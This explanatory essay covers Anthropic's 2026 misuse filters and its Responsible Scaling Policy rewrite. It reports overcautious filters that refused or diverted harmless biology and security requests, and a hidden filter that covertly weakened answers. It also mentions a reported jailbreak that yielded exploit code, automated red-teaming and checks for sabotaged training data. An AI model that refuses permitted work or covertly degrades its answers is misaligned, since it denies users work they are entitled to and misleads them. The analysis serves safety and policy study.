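A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removed most of the computation the filters needed. Their first change, however, increased it. They built a classifier that judges the question and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. It used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, but attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it.

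The savings came from using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first check was a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model had already computed while writing its answer, so it added almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from a small language model, and the system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

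| System | Computing used (old filter = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious holes found per million attack attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter, with separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, stronger classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

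The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old filter's computing, while Sharma and colleagues' 23.7% is a percentage of the main model's, so the two figures do not show a fall from 23.7% to 3.5%. If the old filter in the table used about as much computing as Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or roughly 0.8%, to the computing needed to run the model. This is only an estimate, because the two teams did not test identical filters. Cunningham and colleagues also report a fortyfold reduction in computing, but they measure it against the system in the table that uses the most. Compared with the old filter, the reduction is about 29-fold.

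The new filter reduced refusals much less than it reduced computing. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier work, but by their own measurements the old filter refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a December 2025 trial in which the new filter ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, and it includes every query the filter flagged, whether or not the flag was correct.

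The last column is based on only thirteen discoveries for the old filter and one for the new. If the new filter were as leaky as the old one, a test of that length would still find at most one hole about one time in nine. The evidence that the new filter uses less computing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects better.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

A filter that wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose it receives ten million harmless requests and 100 from real attackers. If it catches 95 of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless ones, 98% of its 5,095 blocks are mistakes.

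More generally, let r be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + d × r]

With f at 0.05% and d at 95%, at least half of all blocks are mistakes unless more than about one request in 1,900 is dangerous. The true share of dangerous requests is probably far smaller, because Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges, apart from its own tests and those it had paid for. A filter that flagged 0.05% of those exchanges would have stopped about 66,500 of them.

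In the example, a company that banned everyone its filter flagged would remove more than fifty innocent customers for every attacker.

A filter can be worthwhile even when nearly all its blocks are mistakes. Suppose each wrongful block wastes $2 of somebody's time. The 5,000 wrongful blocks then cost $10,000, which is a bargain if the 95 catches reduce the chance of an epidemic even slightly. Suppose the company then broadens the filter until it blocks 5% of harmless requests and catches 99 of the 100 attackers. The wrongful blocks now cost $1 million, so the four additional catches cost $990,000, or nearly $250,000 each. That may be a good price for stopping a biological weapon, but it is a poor one for stopping somebody from finding a software flaw that any other model would have found. All these figures are invented, but they show why a company should judge a broader filter by how many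 more attacks it stops and how much harm those attacks would have done.

### A filter made broad on purpose

Anthropic made such a choice in June 2026. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a new model of the same class in two forms. It gave the selected partners Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and made Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with all its filters on, available to everybody.

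The new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Anthropic's apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user. Passing a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called fallback.

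In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

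In biology, the safety margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and the new model could do real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without special training, the new model outperformed sophisticated software built for protein problems. Researchers developing gene therapies need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

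The filters did stop attacks. Outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing the cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner that Anthropic does not name found that Fable 5 had the strongest protections against harmful hacking requests of any model it had tested.

### How often the filters stepped in

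In its launch announcement, Anthropic put fallbacks at less than 5% of sessions on average. Some reports give 0.05% of queries. The lower figure comes from the filter Cunningham and colleagues tested on Sonnet 4.5, months before Fable 5 came out and before Anthropic broadened its coverage. The two rates would differ even for the same filter, because a session can contain many queries and one flagged query is enough to count the whole session.

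Outside testers found higher rates on some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It recorded them on only 2% of a test built from real-world work tasks.

Refusals were far more common in specialist subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model carries out on its own, the filters intervened on about 35% of tasks.

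These rates can all be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of sessions concern biology or security, and the filters interrupt all of those and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then 4.9%, just under Anthropic's 5%. Most customers would rarely notice the filters, but a biologist would hardly be able to use the model.

How much a block hurts users depends on what they get instead. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had Opus 4.8 answer the ones Fable 5 refused. Together the two models scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered most of the questions the filters blocked, and a student asking them would have lost little.

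The filters did more harm on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone. When the filters diverted a task to Opus 4.8, sometimes halfway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the harm exactly. When developers connect their own software to Fable 5, a flagged request fails unless they have set up a fallback.

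### Complaints, and a filter nobody could see

Some of the filters' mistakes were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though it got through about a day later. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. AI Catalog, a news digest, relays a TechCrunch report that security researchers found the filters too strict for legitimate work.

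Users could also trip a filter with text they hadn't written. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If a conversation falls back to a weaker model, it stays there until the user switches back, and the original message may then trip the filter again.

The filter that affected the fewest people drew the worst reaction. Anthropic did not want Fable 5 to help others build leading AI models that might lack adequate safeguards. When the filter detected a request for such help, the system weakened the model's answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

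Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Within about two days, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the filter visible.

Counting wrongful blocks misses this kind of harm. At 0.03%, the filter weakens only 3,000 answers in ten million requests. But nobody could tell which ones, so any developer who got a poor answer had reason to suspect the filter, even if it had never affected their requests.

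Anthropic had practical reasons for hiding the filter. Its developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that people can probe a visible filter until they find a way around it, so the company has to make it tougher, which takes time and causes more false positives. An invisible filter can be narrower. Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong tradeoff and warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but argued in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic should drop this whole category of refusals.

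### A small leak with a large penalty

On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune). Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 launched. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

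The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that such a narrow bypass justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

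Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By the company's account, the leak had given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so the new classifier can't have prevented much harm. It did help resolve the government's concern. Shlegeris had warned about companies building safeguards more to satisfy outsiders than to reduce risk.

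The episode also gives companies a reason to start with broad filters. Anthropic kept selling the model through several days of complaints about false positives, but it lost nearly three weeks of sales over one minor leak. A company that expects the same treatment will choose a wide safety margin even if it believes that most of what the margin blocks is harmless.

### Costs inside the company

Refusal rates also don't measure the work of running a filter. Karnofsky, who has worked at Anthropic since early 2025, lists integrating the filter into products, arranging exemptions, dealing with partners and answering customer complaints. He doubts the effort was worth it.

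Fable 5 gives some idea of the work involved. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The model's system card, the technical report that comes with it, describes different fallback arrangements for the company's apps, for developers' own software and for products where users can't change the setting. Anthropic explains there that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which left precision to be improved later.

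Exemptions require staff, because somebody has to vet each applicant. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Glasswing partners, planned a separate programme for biologists, and takes applications from security professionals who want looser filters on its Opus models. Offering the model through other companies adds further delays. Anthropic put a later biology update into its own products first, while customers who use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait.

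Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and false positives. It acknowledges that this has "real costs for us with customers". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

### What Anthropic narrowed, and what it still blocks

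On 7 August Anthropic released a more precise biology filter. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests. People could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

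The 85% cut also indicates how broad the first version was. If the tests resembled real use, Anthropic was willing to allow about six in seven of the biology requests it had been diverting two months earlier. The company still expected the new filter to catch harmful requests and professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It did not publish how many attacks got through before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower filter protects less well.

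Professional biologists gained much less. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When LatchBio tested the next version, Fable 5.1, on biology problems in September, the model refused every long task and nearly every task about therapies.

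Security work remained difficult too. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% with fallback on a test of command-line computer work, or 79.03% if tasks that needed fallback count as failures. Anthropic told users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

By September, Anthropic was charging users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters blocked before the model had produced anything. It did this to discourage coordinated attacks on the filters, and chose those categories because they had the fewest false positives. It left out cybersecurity, which suggests that its cybersecurity filter was still producing more false positives.

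### Whether to start broad

Anthropic defends its broad filter by saying that a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The broad filter seems less harmful than that delay would have been. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the model she would have been using anyway, while a lawyer or an accountant got a better one immediately. Anthropic has not always chosen to release a model sooner with a broad filter. In April it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners until it had stronger safeguards, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

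Comparing the decision with waiting makes it look somewhat better than it was, because Anthropic could also have started on precision earlier. It knew by April that models of this class would need strong new filters before a general release, and it had been working on them for months, but it doubled the team only in the month before launch. Adding people in April might have prevented some of the summer's false positives, but they would have had to leave other work, perhaps on other safeguards, so the net benefit is uncertain.

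For biology, starting with broad filters still seems right because the possible harm is enormous, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a capable attacker, and it fixed most of the everyday false positives within two months. The remaining burden falls on medical researchers. If a drug project takes longer because its scientists can't use the best model, patients are affected too, and refusal rates don't measure that effect. Exemptions for vetted laboratories should reduce the problem if Anthropic can approve them quickly enough.

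The case for a safety margin is weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them, and the margin blocks some of that work. Anthropic says it does not intend to block all security work, and it sorts requests into four categories by how dangerous they are. In tests after the Amazon report, it found that weaker models could already do some of the work Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Blocking such work hampers honest defenders who rely on Fable 5, while attackers can simply switch to another model. The margin is worthwhile only where it restricts abilities that other models lack, so Anthropic has to redraw the boundary whenever competitors catch up.

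## Promising safeguards years ahead

Anthropic could narrow its biology filter two months after launch because it could see what the filter was blocking. Choosing safeguards for models that don't exist yet is harder. Anthropic began trying to do this publicly in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy consisted of if-then commitments grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As its models became more capable, Anthropic would move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, and later to ASL-4 and ASL-5. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 but never finished defining the two higher levels, and in February 2026 it stopped trying to list safeguards in advance.

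### Why the higher levels stayed vague

In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, planning to fill in each one once it had a better idea of what models at that level could do. Anthropic later explained that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Language models in 2023 mostly answered questions in a chat window. Within three years they could browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks alone, and each new ability brought new risks.

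Anthropic also promised at first to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped this promise in March 2025, according to the revision log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), because models don't gain dangerous abilities in fixed groups. A model might be close to helping with weapons, for example, but still far from automating research.

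Even the detailed parts of the first version needed changing. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the extra days had made the tests better. The schedule had led staff to test often when they should have tested thoroughly, so the company extended the interval to six months. It also removed a fixed rule about how much computing to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because research tended to make such rules outdated. These corrections were small, but Anthropic needed them within 13 months, even though they concerned testing that it fully controlled.

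*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, repeated the promise with the largest consequences, a "core commitment" not to train or deploy models unless safeguards kept "risks below acceptable levels". Because Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, it had in effect promised to stop until it built safeguards it could not yet describe.

Staff had a rough idea of what ASL-4 and ASL-5 would involve. They generally took them to mean protecting the model weights against government-backed hackers, and perhaps making the models resist jailbreaks by the same attackers (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need these protections within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them that fast without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. The think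 tank RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It rewrote the policy before any model reached those levels.

### Karnofsky's case against fixed promises

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and led the work on it. He doesn't think strict promises are safer by default. He wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", and thinks a promise made years ahead often reduces risk less than it could for the same pain.

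Promising safeguards years ahead may commit people to the wrong work. Anthropic's researchers built the biology classifiers largely because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks. Karnofsky counts this as a partial success, because he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved as much without the policy. But he wonders whether moderate protection on many subjects would have been more useful than very strong protection on a few. He has similar doubts about some of the security work.

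People who find a requirement unreasonable may also come to resent safety work in general. Or they may focus on satisfying the requirement's wording and lose sight of its purpose, which Karnofsky calls "goodharting", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target.

Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. That would have badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little for the public. His most worrying claim is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not believe that Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

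A decision from February 2026 shows why outsiders might still worry. Anthropic's policy then had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The decision may well have been right, but the evidence was ambiguous and the opposite answer would have been very expensive, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the expense influenced the decision.

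When Anthropic had similar doubts about Opus 4 and biology in 2025, it switched on the ASL-3 protections. It was able to sustain them, so it lost little by assuming the worst. The same caution about a threshold that triggers a pause of several years would have been ruinous. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company's assessment is distorted when it could not bear the consequences of the result.

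Karnofsky concludes that a good target should be ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning it will have been worth pursuing even if the company's expectations turn out to be wrong. Resistance to jailbreaks on weapons questions was ambitious and proved achievable. Staff interpreted the ASL-3 security standard in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other out of reach. The ASL-4 goals were not close to achievable, and the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. He compares this to running, where he expects a faster time over five kilometres if he aims for his personal record than for the world record.

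### What version 3 changed

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful governments couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it does promise more modest steps, such as keeping central records of its AI development and having AI search them for signs of sabotage. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse by people with basic training, whatever its competitors do.

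The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with deadlines. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because the company failed to meet it. Anthropic does not have to stop training a model if it misses a goal. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure.

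Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. It can conclude that a model poses a serious risk and still go ahead, provided it explains why it thinks the benefits justify this. Karnofsky thinks this makes it easier for the company to be candid, because admitting a high risk no longer forces it to stop.

GovAI found that in the rewrite, Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment and specified safeguards only for the next capability level, where it had previously looked two levels ahead. Two weeks after the difficult decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's work. It also removed a promise to explain, once a model crossed that threshold, how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

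The new policy also dropped its references to hacking. The old one had listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, without setting a formal threshold. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than two months after the change, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's main policy on catastrophic risk therefore omitted one of the threats that most changed its releases in 2026. The company dealt with the threat anyway, which suggests that a policy's list of threats is a poor guide to what the company will need to do.

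The thresholds were no easier to define in Version 3. Anthropic reworded the automated research threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's main justification for version 3 was that a careful company might make the world less safe by stopping alone, because less careful companies would then set the pace. Earlier versions addressed this with an escape clause. In 2023, according to GovAI, the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

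Version 3 replaces the escape clause with three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and no competitor is close to having one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it has a significant lead |
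| Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument about its own | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

The most likely situation is probably that several companies are close together and at least one is careless. None of these promises would then require Anthropic to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. Anthropic could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so even where the clauses don't apply.

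The clauses also change what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. GovAI points out that the company used to start from strong safeguards and might weaken them if others lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models and security, and that lack of information now leaves Anthropic with the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones.

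Karnofsky regards these clauses as a way to signal intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would require a different mechanism. A promise to pause even without proof that competitors were behaving well could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought wise. He also rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If he's right, a promise to pause when others pause would rarely take effect, however well Anthropic worded it.

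GovAI nevertheless welcomes the third promise because it encourages companies to compete on safeguards. It could also be the easiest to apply, since Anthropic needs evidence about only one competitor's safeguard.

### Flexibility to do nothing

Karnofsky concedes the most obvious objection, that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". The policy requires Risk Reports and a Roadmap but can't ensure that either is good. He hopes outsiders will compare different companies' documents and press the weaker companies to improve.

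Researchers at GovAI at first reacted badly to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. On reflection they became more positive, because they had never thought the company was likely to pause and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

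GovAI and Karnofsky disagree about what a pause would achieve. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred others to act, while a report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends the release would have much less effect. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit. Nobody has evidence that settles this, because no leading company has stopped for long enough to show how governments would respond. A pause after an alarming accident might also persuade more people than a pause prompted by an ambiguous test.

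The complaint about broken trust is easier to assess. A reader who replied to Karnofsky's post had often asked Anthropic employees about the policy, and reports being told more than a dozen times that it bound the company. The employees often added that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. The reader had warned them that no AI company could protect its models from government hackers in time, and says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, though the policy always allowed for revision.

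Both think the old security goal was unrealistic. But if the reader's account is accurate, Anthropic's staff were badly overconfident about what they could build, which is a reason to discount their later assurances too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, objects to the standard itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls the example that Anthropic wants others to follow "woefully inadequate", and says the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

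An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a company promises a particular safeguard three years ahead, with a 40% chance that the safeguard is the right one and a 90% chance that the company keeps its promise. The chance of having the right safeguard in place is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If the company waits, it will know more and have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, but with no promise to keep, it may not build anything. Waiting is better only if the chance that the company builds the safeguard it chooses is above 0.36 / 0.8, or 45%.

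These numbers are invented, but they help explain why Karnofsky and the critics can accept most of the same facts and still disagree. Karnofsky stresses how often early choices are wrong, while the critics stress how often a company under commercial pressure will fail to act. The example also supports a compromise, in which a company promises the effort and leaves the choice of safeguard open. GovAI proposes two commitments that don't require Anthropic to predict which safeguards it will need: minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

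### What the Roadmap's first goals taught

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026 and stated how confident it was of reaching several of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can compare the plans with the results.

| Goal | Deadline | Confidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March; no further goal followed |
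| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check a sample of training data against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Done, then dropped as a routine check |
| Assess models' alignment, partly by examining their inner workings | 1 October 2026 | High for most of it, moderate for the inner workings | Done, with less testing of the method than planned |

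Anthropic judged these results itself, and its goals varied a lot in difficulty. One modest goal was to write a report on data retention. Anthropic wanted the report because it promises some business customers not to keep their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. After finishing it, the company decided in May not to set another dated goal, saying that it had begun a major project on data retention and that its other internal processes would keep the work moving. In June it started keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, probably as a result of that project. It made this change without a public deadline, as Karnofsky would have hoped.

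Automated red-teaming was a more ambitious goal. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic had been paying outside bug hunters to do this to its biological weapons filters. It then built an automated system to do the same. According to Anthropic (2026), when both were tested with eight forbidden questions on three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months.

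Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If people and the machine had been equally good, the machine would have won all 23 untied comparisons about once in 8.4 million tries (2²³). That figure overstates the evidence, because a trick that works on one generation of a filter may well work on the next. But even if we count each question only once, the machine would win eight out of eight by chance only once in 256 tries. The comparison was also demanding, since the machine had to match the best human submission, not just the average one.

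This result is more encouraging about Anthropic's testing than about its filters. The company can now look for weaknesses in a new filter within two days and fix them before release, but an attacker who built a similar system could search just as fast. The result also makes red-teaming the clearest example of a goal that was both ambitious and achievable. Anthropic called it a research problem on which progress was hard to predict, and finished almost three months early. The system will probably remain useful when the filters change or cover other threats, so it comes close to Karnofsky's idea of a robustly beneficial goal.

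### What it means to find nothing

Anthropic was worried that some of its training material might teach its models to act against Claude's constitution, the public document describing how it wants them to behave. This could happen by accident or because someone had tampered with the material. The company had Claude inspect a representative sample of its training data and rewards. The inspection found no problems beyond those that existing reviews were already catching, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. It later repeated the check on another sample, with the same result.

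How reassuring this is depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a share p of the training examples are bad. If the company draws n examples at random and independently, the chance that it sees no bad ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is reasonably compatible with finding nothing. For large n, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a company that inspects 3,000 examples and finds nothing can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad. A collection of ten million examples could still contain almost 10,000 bad ones. To lower that limit to 100, the company would have to inspect 300,000 examples and find nothing.

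Anthropic did not state its sample size when it announced the result, so outsiders can't calculate the limit. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad example it sees. If Claude recognised only half of them, the limit would double to 6/n. Anthropic had aimed to find only serious problems that Claude could detect, but a clever saboteur would try to plant problems that Claude would miss.

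Dropping the routine check still seems reasonable. Existing reviews were catching whatever it caught, so it added little, and the staff running it could do something more useful. The result is much more reassuring about common mistakes, which even a modest sample would probably reveal, than about sabotage, which might take only a few hundred examples. It also applies only to the data Anthropic sampled, so it makes sense to repeat the check occasionally as the data change.

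Under the old approach, Anthropic might have written this check into the policy and kept running it for years because it had promised to. The Roadmap allowed it to try the check, learn that it added little, and stop within eight months. The same freedom would also let the company drop a check because it was finding too many problems. Publishing the sample size and results would help outsiders judge why a check was dropped.

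### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold it had found hard to define. Under the July version of the policy, a company-wide speed-up counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at twice the baseline rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because each year's gain multiplies the last. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, a company would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since they might still have to wait for computing power.

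In early November, Anthropic warned investors in its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

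METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. It also found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. This supports GovAI's concern about companies assessing their own work, although Anthropic had given METR the data that revealed the understatement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

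Acting on expected progress is sensible when safeguards take months to build. Karnofsky's argument about pressure may also help explain why Anthropic was willing to do so. The same finding could have forced a pause under the old policy, but under version 3 it led mainly to planned safety work and to an outside review if the public Risk Report leaves out important information. Anthropic had other reasons to be candid, including METR's findings and its legal duties to investors, so this one case can't show that the policy rewrite was the reason.

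Anthropic announced the finding before some of the safeguards meant to accompany it were due. In its Roadmap, the company had thought such acceleration plausible as soon as early 2027 and expected to finish most of its goals by then. The goals for comprehensive internal records and automated investigations of attacks were due in January 2027, and broad security improvements in July.

Three weeks later the company announced that it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that training the next generation of models required better alignment and security than Anthropic then had. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he adds that no incident prompted the decision. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American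 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also announced a pause in general releases to let safety and security keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

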